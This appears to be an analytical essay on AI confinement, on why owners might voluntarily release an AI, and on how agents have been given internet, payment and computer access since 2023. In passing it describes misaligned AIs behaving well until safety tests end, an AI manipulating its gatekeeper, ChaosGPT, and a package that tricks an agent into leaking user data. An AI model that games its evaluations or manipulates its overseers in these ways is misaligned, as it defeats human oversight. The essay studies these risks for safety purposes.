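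The first kind of mistake is misjudging a system's capability. In 2016 Sotala observed that AI researchers used no confinement and that many of their systems had direct connections to the internet. He thought this reasonable, since the systems were nowhere near general intelligence. But the same reasoning could be right for decades and then become wrong, and a team would have no warning from the earlier years that its next system was the exception. He hoped researchers would add safeguards when their systems started to look more general, and said this would depend on the safety culture of the field and of each group.

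A team can also be wrong about an AI's values, even if it works carefully. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Its tests catch 90 of the dangerous ones and never fail a safe one. The laboratory then releases 910 systems, ten of them dangerous, even though the staff followed their procedure and all ten passed. These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory would have fewer systems and less idea of how many dangerous ones it misses. The catch rate could also be much lower for misaligned AIs that understand the test, because they would have a reason to behave well until it was over.

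This makes the more modest use of the box, for testing, a route to release. Under Chalmers's plan to remove the barriers in stages, people open the box because testing appears to have shown that the AI is safe. If that result is wrong, the barriers will only have delayed the release of an unsafe AI, even if they never failed.

An AI that people trust would also be in a stronger position than one that broke out. Sotala contrasts an AI that has to stop its programmers from shutting it down with one whose programmers are sure it is safe and help it grow quickly. If those programmers work for a large corporation or a state, they could use their employer's resources to support the AI. An escaped AI would have to steal or earn resources while people were looking for it.

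Confidence can also combine with the other motives. A company that stands to earn billions from a release has a reason to find its own safety tests convincing. Even without lying to anyone, it may question results that support a delay more closely than results that support release.

People who release an AI because they are confident it is safe may be right, and releasing a safe AI is the outcome alignment researchers hope for. This motive therefore supports the argument only when the confidence is mistaken, and better tests would make such mistakes rarer. The same tests would do little to stop a terrorist, or a dying man who already knows the odds. Confidence is the most worrying of the five motives, but it would become the least worrying if people learned to verify an AI's values reliably.

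Nobody has that method yet, and the five motives are different enough that removing one would leave the rest. Premise 4 therefore looks plausible for any large and varied group of owners, though we can't tell from the list how often a motive would outweigh caution. Together with the first two premises, it means that a perfect barrier protects the world from an AI only as long as the owner wants to keep using the barrier.

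### Between release and escape

An AI escapes when it gains access that its keepers meant to deny it, while voluntary release happens when someone "entitled or able" to grant access does so knowingly. Some cases don't fit clearly into either category.

An engineer who has the administrator's password might connect an AI against the company's orders. The company would call this a breach, but it would be a voluntary release if the engineer acted knowingly and the AI neither manipulated anybody nor used a flaw. The definition requires that the person be able to open the box but doesn't require permission, so it would also cover a thief who stole a model and connected it.

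In a harder example from Chalmers, an AI could tell its creators that, once outside, it would cure disease, end poverty and save people who would otherwise die within days or months. If the promises are false, the AI has escaped by manipulation. Opening the box is a voluntary release if the promises are true and the gatekeeper has weighed the risks, even though the AI suggested it. But suppose that every promise is true, and that the AI chose them because it knew the gatekeeper's daughter was ill and left out its other plans. The definitions don't settle this case because they don't say when persuasion becomes manipulation. One reasonable test is whether the gatekeeper would still agree after learning how and why the AI chose its words. An outsider could rarely apply this test, since even the gatekeeper may not know the answer.

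A user might install an AI agent and approve a page of permissions without reading it. The agent has not escaped, because nobody meant to deny it anything. The release is still voluntary if the user understood that the page gave the agent full control of the computer. But if the user thought the agent would only read a calendar, and the page also let it make payments, then the user clicked the button knowingly without realizing that it gave the agent access to money. The definitions do not specify whether the person must know about the access or only about the act. Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box experiment were stricter, and did not count it as a release if the AI player tricked the gatekeeper into typing the words.

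If the keepers meant to isolate the machine but left a connection open by mistake, an AI that uses the connection has escaped, because the oversight is a technical weakness and nobody knowingly gave the AI the connection. This holds even if the AI did nothing clever and did not know the connection was off limits, since "escape" describes a failure of the barrier and does not require a plot. If the keepers never thought about the connection, they neither meant to deny it nor knowingly granted it, so neither definition applies.

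Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. The industry calls this "releasing the weights", but publication gives people access to the model without connecting it to anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* repeated an early warning that published weights would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, which is mainly a worry about what people would do with a model. For confinement, the problem is that everyone who downloads the model becomes a gatekeeper. Someone who then gives it a browser and a bank account has voluntarily released it in the sense used here. By publishing, the developer gives up the power to stop this or take the copies back. If the developer also knew that some downloader would almost certainly do it, the definitions support treating publication either as the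 release itself or as only making the release possible.

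## Why one release among many actors might be enough

Most owners with a motive to release an AI would probably still decide against it. But if many people hold dangerous systems, a release can become likely even if each holder is unlikely to carry one out. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected a large enough pool of leading developers to contain at least one team willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI.

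### Small chances and many actors

Suppose that n actors each hold a system they could release, and that each has the same probability p of releasing it in a given year, whatever the others do. The probability that one actor holds back is 1 − p, and the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one release is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor has a 1% chance of releasing its AI in any given year (p = 1%), it would keep the box shut for about a hundred years on average. The chance of at least one release within a year is 4.9% with five actors, 39.5% with 50 and 99.3% with 500. Extra years have the same effect as extra actors, so five actors also reach 39.5% over ten years.

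With 500 actors, keeping the yearly chance of at least one release to 1% would require each actor's yearly chance to be about 1 in 50,000. A single laboratory that improves its safety culture barely changes the total, because the other 499 actors remain as they were.

Nobody has measured p, and the 1% is only an illustration. Actors also differ, which makes a release more likely than if they all had the average p. If 499 of 500 actors would never release their systems and the last one certainly would, the average p is only 0.2%. Putting that average into the formula gives a 63% chance of a release, but the real chance is 100%.

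### A rule that binds everyone

The actors are not really independent either. They may live under the same laws, run the same safety tests and watch each other's products. Suppose there is a probability of one half that a shared rule binds everyone, in which case nobody releases anything. Otherwise each actor has a p of 2%. The average actor is exactly as risky as before, but the totals change:

| Number of actors | Independent, 1% each | Shared rule holds half the time, otherwise 2% each |
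|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% |

With five actors, the rule makes almost no difference. With 500, it halves the chance of a release. Extra actors add risk only when the rule fails, which happens half the time, so the total chance can't exceed 50%. A rule that held nine times in ten would lower that maximum to 10%, however many actors there were. Making each actor more careful would achieve much less. If each of the 500 actors cut its chance of a release from 2% to 1% when the rule fails, the total would still be 49.7%.

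A rule limits the chance of a release only while it holds. If a coin toss decided each year whether the rule held, the chance of at least one release among 500 actors within ten years would be 99.9%. The rule also has to cover nearly everybody. If a law completely stops 450 of the 500 actors and each of the other 50 has a 1% chance of a release per year, the chance of at least one release in a given year is still 39.5%. The law would have to stop 495 of them to bring that down to 4.9%.

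A rule that holds half the time bunches releases together without reducing their average number, which is five a year for 500 actors in both columns. Some years would have none and others about ten. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that their AI is safe, explains why bunching matters when AI systems misbehave inside one company. The developer can tighten its controls after each attempt if the systems misbehave one at a time, but it may not have time to respond if they all misbehave at once. A government facing ten releases in one year would have a similar problem.

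Because the actors compete, each becomes more likely to release its AI once a rival has done so and profited.

### The unilateralist's curse

The actors in this calculation don't have to be greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who all want what is best for the world. Each can take some step that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with a random error. Anyone who thinks the value is positive goes ahead. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, even if the average estimate is correct. They named this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

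Suppose that releasing an AI is worth −1 to the world, and that each actor's estimate of this value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly favours release only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that five actors all avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. So at least one of the five wrongly favours release about 58% of the time, even though none of them is selfish and their estimates are unbiased.

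Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier and one of the paper's historical examples, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse makes mistaken confidence a more serious motive for release. If several laboratories assess similar systems, the laboratory with the most favourable assessment will tend to be the one that releases its system, and its assessment is also the most likely to be too favourable. Profit makes this worse, because if each of the five actors would also gain 0.5 for itself, it would release its system whenever it estimated the value to the world at above −0.5. Each actor would then release wrongly 31% of the time, and at least one of the five would do so 84% of the time.

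The effect is much weaker when the danger is obvious. If release is worth −3, one actor errs about 0.13% of the time, and at least one of five errs about 0.7% of the time. With 500 actors, the chance that at least one errs is still 49%, but this figure depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve, so it isn't a reliable estimate.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. Someone who knows about it can allow for it by asking what would probably be true if everybody else had decided against release. Bostrom and colleagues agree, and calculate how cautious such an agent should be. In their example, the true values of possible actions and the errors in judging them both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two agents, each should act only if its estimate is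 above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1. This works if the agents know roughly how many others there are and expect them to be equally careful. A company that thinks its rivals are about to release has a reason to lower its threshold.

The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses history to argue against the idea. People have often benefited from those who ignored the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might have done badly in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. The record is also a poor guide to irreversible disasters, since a unilateral act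 that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

A binding vote would remove most of the curse in the example. If the five actors followed the majority, a mistaken release would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, which would lower its probability from 58% to about 3%. But if all five relied on the same faulty safety test, voting would be no better than asking one of them.

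### Whether one release would suffice

People have already connected many AI systems to the internet without causing a global catastrophe, so release alone is not enough to cause one. The fifth premise was about the release of a system both misaligned and capable enough to do enormous harm. If 500 actors each have a 1% chance of release per year, but only one release in a hundred leads to catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 4.9%, rather than the 99.3% it would be if every release led to one.

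The premise is most convincing when the released system is far ahead of every other. If it can develop weapons or break into computers in ways that nobody else understands, no other system can stop it, so one dangerous release may be enough. It might not remain a single system for long, because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out, even an AGI that was expensive to develop could be cheap to copy and could therefore spread quickly.

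This argument is less convincing when many systems are about equally capable. A misaligned AI that steals money or attacks power stations would face banks, police forces and security companies with AIs as capable as itself and more computers to run them on. Defenders have begun to use AI this way. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it first asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards. It then used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on open-weight models. This single case involved defending computers rather than people, but it suggests that wide access to AI can also help with containment.

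Institutions can also learn from a release that fails without causing a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* gives a formula for repeated attempts by AI systems to cause a catastrophe, and it can be adapted to repeated releases. Suppose that each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 9% chance of failing so visibly that governments stop all further releases. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, however many actors might release a system. This is much more reassuring than a formula in which the risk approaches certainty as releases accumulate. But it holds only if governments can and will stop everyone after the first visible failure, and they could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The paper also cautions that the attempts are not independent, because an AI may learn from a failure that goes undetected.

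Bostrom was sceptical that a large number of AIs would keep each other in check. If developers had copied the same design, all the AIs might have the same flaw. They might also compete with each other without doing humans any good. Bostrom compared this to early humans, whose rivalries did little for other hominid species. Even harmless-looking programs can interact badly, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. And a balance of power that protected humans might not last.

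Bostrom's other reply was that offence may have an advantage over defence. He imagined a microorganism that could devastate the natural environment and would be cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. An equally capable defender would not help much, because it would have to protect everything from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. He would expect someone to release the organism eventually, and thought the chance of avoiding this would fall as more actors gained access to the technology.

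An advantage for attackers seems more plausible in biology than in computer security. A company that finds a flaw in its software before attackers do can send out a fix within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, produce and give to people. Still, the offence argument requires only one field in which an attacker can cause a catastrophe with few resources, provided that the released AI can operate in it.

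Many releases might also add up to enough even if no single one is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes one group deploying a powerful system that manages the development of other AI systems. The system lacks some key ability that would make it unstoppable, but combining it with another group's work produces an AI that has that ability. Neither group alone is responsible, because they failed to coordinate on what their deployments would do together. The paper calls the gradual build-up of such deployments "AI pollution".

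Human dependence can build up in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition may lead people to hand more and more power to AI systems, until society no longer responds to human control, even if each system does what its user intended. Sotala and Yampolskiy had earlier suggested that society could come to rely on AGIs so heavily that replacing them would be hard even if they stopped obeying. In these scenarios, the number of releases matters more than whether any occurs. People would have longer to notice the problem than after a sudden attack, but there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

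### How many actors there are

The number to put into the formula depends on who counts as an actor. Very few companies can train the most capable models. By spring 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all had models that scored above 155 on the AI capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6.

Far more people can deploy a model than can train one, but the customers of a closed model are not independent of each other. Its developer can monitor what they do, refuse certain requests and close their accounts, so one company's policy binds them all, much like the shared rule in the table. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware needs nobody's permission, so the number of independent actors depends mostly on how good open-weight models are.

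Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores even earlier with models they kept private.

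The gap looks wider on some other measures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in the ability most relevant to breaking into computers. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, reports that private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, suggest that public tests understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two. But it also says that private testers often use outside hosting companies, some of which may run the open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

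With a lag of a few months, a dangerous ability that only five companies have in January could be available to many independent users by summer. The yearly chance of a release could then move quickly from the first row of the table towards the last.

Not everybody who can download a large model can run it. @IT describes Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as impractically large for users to run on their own machines. Many of its users therefore have to rent access from a hosting company, which could refuse to serve them. But the hosting business is already large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI had handled through its developer service at the end of March. The paper also judges Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent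 tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, so people have reason to use them for real work.

These facts put the third and fifth premises in tension. A release is most likely when hundreds of actors hold similar systems, but then no system is far ahead of the rest and others may be able to contain it. An open-weight model that lags by four months would come out when several companies already had something better. One release is most likely to be enough when a single system is far ahead, but then only a few actors can release it, and the formula gives 4.9% rather than 99.3%. So the argument can't combine the largest number of actors with the most dangerous system. For it to work, either each of a few leading companies must be quite likely to release something dangerous, or a system well behind the leaders must still be able to cause a catastrophe. The second case would depend on offence having the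 advantage, or on many releases adding up.

### Forbidding release or making it costly

In one respect, voluntary release is clearly easier to prevent than escape. A misaligned AI has no reason to obey a law against escaping, but a company that connects its AI to a bank account can be identified and punished. Governments can forbid the connection, make the company pay for the risk, or limit the supply of chips so that fewer actors have dangerous systems. Societies have often made people use safety measures, and they could also require the use of a working box.

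Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from biology. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing the work, although a few enthusiastic researchers could have ended it early.

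Sotala and Yampolskiy, who helped develop the argument from voluntary release, still listed regulation alongside confinement and oracle AI as a promising medium-term measure. A commenter on Sotala's 2018 summary suggested that regulation might help if corporations began to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, but warned that the details would be hard to get right.

Some existing commitments and proposals would limit what an AI can do, as well as who can build one. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only one of the systems an AI might control, though an extremely important one, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance. The essay *Keep The Future Human* proposes strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality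 and capability. A developer could then be liable without having been careless, which would give it a reason to make its systems less autonomous. But a court couldn't collect more in damages than the company's assets, so liability for a larger catastrophe would need support from compulsory insurance or some other charge in advance.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty. It would not pursue goals in the world, which makes it close to an oracle. They also suggest using it to check the proposed actions of AI agents and block dangerous ones. A system that only answers questions would not satisfy an owner who wants an AI to act, and someone could put it in a loop with a program that carries out its answers. Using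 it to check agents looks more useful against voluntary release, because owners could still use agents, but this works only for owners who choose or are required to install the check.

Treaty proposals tend to focus more on whether dangerous systems are built than on what they are connected to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. Limits on training are easier to enforce because large collections of chips are expensive and hard to hide, while connecting a finished model to a browser takes a short program on a private computer. If a treaty kept the number of dangerous systems small, governments would have fewer owners to watch.

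Countries might also agree to such a treaty out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state that weighs the gains from racing to superintelligence against the possible harm from a misaligned one, using a 15% risk of catastrophe based on surveys of researchers. In the simplest version, racing stops being worthwhile if the state considers the catastrophe more than about seven times as bad as the expected gain is good. Many governments would presumably consider it that bad, but they disagree about the probability, and the surveys measure opinion rather than an observed rate.

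Controls on chips provide some evidence that governments can affect the number of capable actors. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips. Western companies had also made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. The article says Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could go from being three to six months behind to as much as nine. That is a forecast, and restrictions on China would not affect an American open-weight model such as Amazon Ergo.

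### Who would keep to the rules

The unilateralist's curse can reappear between countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each nation has its own law, the nation with the most favourable view of a risky step is the most likely to allow it. A treaty that every signatory has to ratify can fail for the opposite reason, since the government most pessimistic about it can block it for everyone else. The microbiologists of 1974 had an easier task because their profession was fairly small, they could meet in one place, and no trillion-dollar industry was waiting for the results.

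The American government considered restricting open-weight models in 2026, mainly over its accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models. After Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Industry groups objected almost at once. @IT reports that 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week. Governments may still be able to pass such a law, but the letter shows how many companies would lobby against it.

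Promises by individual developers have also weakened under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge concerned developing models rather than connecting them, but a company under too much competitive pressure to delay a model will probably also find it hard to withhold features that customers want.

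Bostrom had described this problem nine years earlier. He imagined a developer that needed six extra months to make a finished AI safe, and argued that in a close race it would lose its lead by taking them. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were only four months behind the frontier, and the leading closed developers are even closer to each other. On those figures, a company that stopped on its own would not keep dangerous systems out of the world for those six months. A rule that stopped all the leading companies together would solve this problem, at least until the open-weight developers caught up.

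In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Donald Trump, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it was voluntary and that no court could enforce it. A signatory could therefore leave if complying became expensive, and the accord placed no obligation on Moonshot, Zhipu AI or the people who had downloaded their models.

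## Access to the internet, money and machines since 2023

When Sotala first wrote about owners who might release an AI, his examples were trading programs and missile defences, because nobody had a general-purpose AI. Companies began to sell systems closer to that in 2023. The access people have given these systems since then is the best available test of two of the premises: that access is valuable, and that somebody will have a motive to grant it.

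### From a chat window to a browser

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered questions in a chat window, much like an oracle. Later that month, the company announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look things up on the web, run code and use other companies' services. OpenAI did confine the browser, which could fetch pages but not submit forms, so ChatGPT could use it to read about a product but not to order one.

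Users went further than the company did. Around the same time, a developer published Auto-GPT, which Bengio later used as his example of how to turn a language model into an agent. Users had to approve each command unless they switched on a "continuous mode". In April, somebody used this mode to run a version called ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity. It searched the web for information on powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing else.

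Within only weeks, one user among many had given an AI both internet access and a murderous goal. This is weaker evidence of what people would do with a dangerous system, since the user presumably expected it to fail. The most likely motive was amusement, which is not on Sotala's list.

Plugins worked only with services that somebody had built a connection to. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed with similar agents in 2025. Such an agent can use almost any website that a person can, without the website's owner having to build anything for it.

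Developers restricted these agents to very different degrees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, has limited network access from its command line, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Once Comet has a task, it proceeds without asking, and the user can't easily steer it until it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) for Comet, and no published safety tests of it by Perplexity or anybody else.

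The owner of a website may not want an AI agent there, even if the user does. Six of the 30 agents in the Index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and the company Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended agents that ignore websites' instructions to bots, arguing that they act for the user as a human assistant would. Voluntary release depends only on what the AI's own keepers choose, so a user who sends an agent to a site that tries to keep it out has still released it voluntarily. The early debate did not consider third parties who might object.

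### Agents on people's own machines

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer rather than on a company's servers under that company's rules, and users give it instructions through ordinary messaging apps. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), agents of this type can work with a user's files, command line, email, calendar and online accounts, and people have trusted them with smart-home devices and stock trades. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, making it the sixth most-starred project there. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so the count measures interest better than use.

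An OpenClaw agent can also gain new abilities by installing "skills" that other people have written, or by changing its own code. A user who approves the agent today may therefore be approving abilities it does not have yet.

*After the Party* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's public registry of skills, found that the number of skills nearly doubled between March and July 2026. Tens of thousands contained signs that they ran shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) and used the network. The study examined the skills' text without running them, so some may do less than they appear to. Users would struggle to find out for themselves, because few people had left feedback on the skills and the automatic security scanners in the study caught only between 22% and 61% of what they should have caught. Many people probably chose to install a skill without knowing what access came with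 it.

The security firm Censys found more than 21,000 publicly exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 in late March, with more than 15,000 open to attack through known flaws. Both figures count installations that strangers could reach from the internet. They do not measure how many agents could reach the internet themselves, because an OpenClaw agent can do so whether or not outsiders can contact it. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to faulty configuration, cloud hosting and explicit user choice, of which only the last is clearly a knowing decision.

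Some users confined their agents to separate computers. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Apple's Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines on which to run their agents around the clock. Using a separate machine is sensible because it keeps the agent away from the owner's personal files. But if the machine has an internet connection and an email account, this setup protects the owner much more than it protects anyone else.

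### How often people approve each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before changing a file or running a command, so every user was a gatekeeper who made many small decisions a day. Anthropic has published more data on how users responded to these requests than any other developer in the Index, but it also sells the product.

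Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That seems a reasonable way to supervise changes to code, since a user can restore an earlier version, but it works less well for actions nobody can undo, because the user may interrupt too late.

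The median turn of this unsupervised work lasted about 45 seconds, but turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually trusting the agent with more.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' own agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring, although 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and often could not tell whether an action was real or simulated, or whether somebody reviewed it later.

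Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for the most complex. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which was also the original argument for expecting delegation.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That could be consistent with careful review, since most prompts were probably for safe commands. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were much more willing to object to a plan than to a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's earlier *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode, had warned that skipping the checks could be destructive and should be done only in isolated environments. Some of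 those sessions may have been in isolated environments, but the figures don't show how many.

To see whether people were really reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval never caused the command to run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Its published totals are enough to work out all four combinations:

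| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 89.6%, so adding the human would have made almost no difference. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

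The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, in an environment set up for the study, so they had little to lose. People may be more careful with their own files, but the 13.6% figure would have to improve very much to represent a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. The company argued that auto mode was safer than manual review and let users leave the agent to work for longer. Teams that adopted auto mode delivered about 25% more code changes, although they may have differed from other teams to begin with.

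The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He gave the example of a malicious software package whose test instructions tell an agent to first fetch some files with a tool that secretly steals the user's data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop that.

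Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, the testers in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands without being persuaded, probably because they had already approved so many harmless ones. The company responded by handing most of the approval decisions to software.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic's figures cover only one company's products, but the AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It rates autonomy on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. People often designed business agents at level 1 or 2, then deployed them at levels 3 to 5, where an incoming email or a change in a database could trigger them with nobody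 involved. The Index's website describes 13 of the 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. The Index can't show how common autonomy is among AI products in general, because an agent needed a fair amount of it to be included.

The safeguards varied as much as the autonomy:

- 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that could act autonomously had none.
- Nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and another nine had no documented guardrails at all.
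- For 25, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.
- For 23, there was no information about testing by outsiders.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents. A developer may have run good tests without publishing them, but outsiders then have to take its word, and the most worrying motive for release was mistaken confidence. Businesses that deploy these agents are in a similar position, because they often cannot inspect the model. The platform's supplier, in turn, cannot foresee how each customer will use it.

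### Money

Strict confinement would give an AI no money, but the companies that build payment systems have mostly tried to let agents spend within limits. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user can approve a particular basket of goods. The user can also sign an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, that lets the agent buy when nobody is watching.

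A spending cap resembles Lampson's masking, since the buyer sets the terms. It limits how much the account holder can lose, but does less to limit what the agent can do with the money. A cap of $200 would stop an agent from emptying an account but not from renting a server.

Many agents still ask for approval before making a payment. Staufer and colleagues found four that required approval only for high-risk steps, such as logging in and making payments. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) concluded from the Index that companies were already preparing agents to fill shopping carts and reorder stock, but had no shared framework for establishing an agent's identity, its permissions, or who was responsible for its actions. Anthropic identified a group of tool calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but could not tell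 whether the trades really took place.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran Project Vend, which put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic, Claude chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. But its email tool could not send real emails, Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

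Claude lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claude bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. Claude also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up almost all of its customers. It announced that it would stop giving discounts but was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

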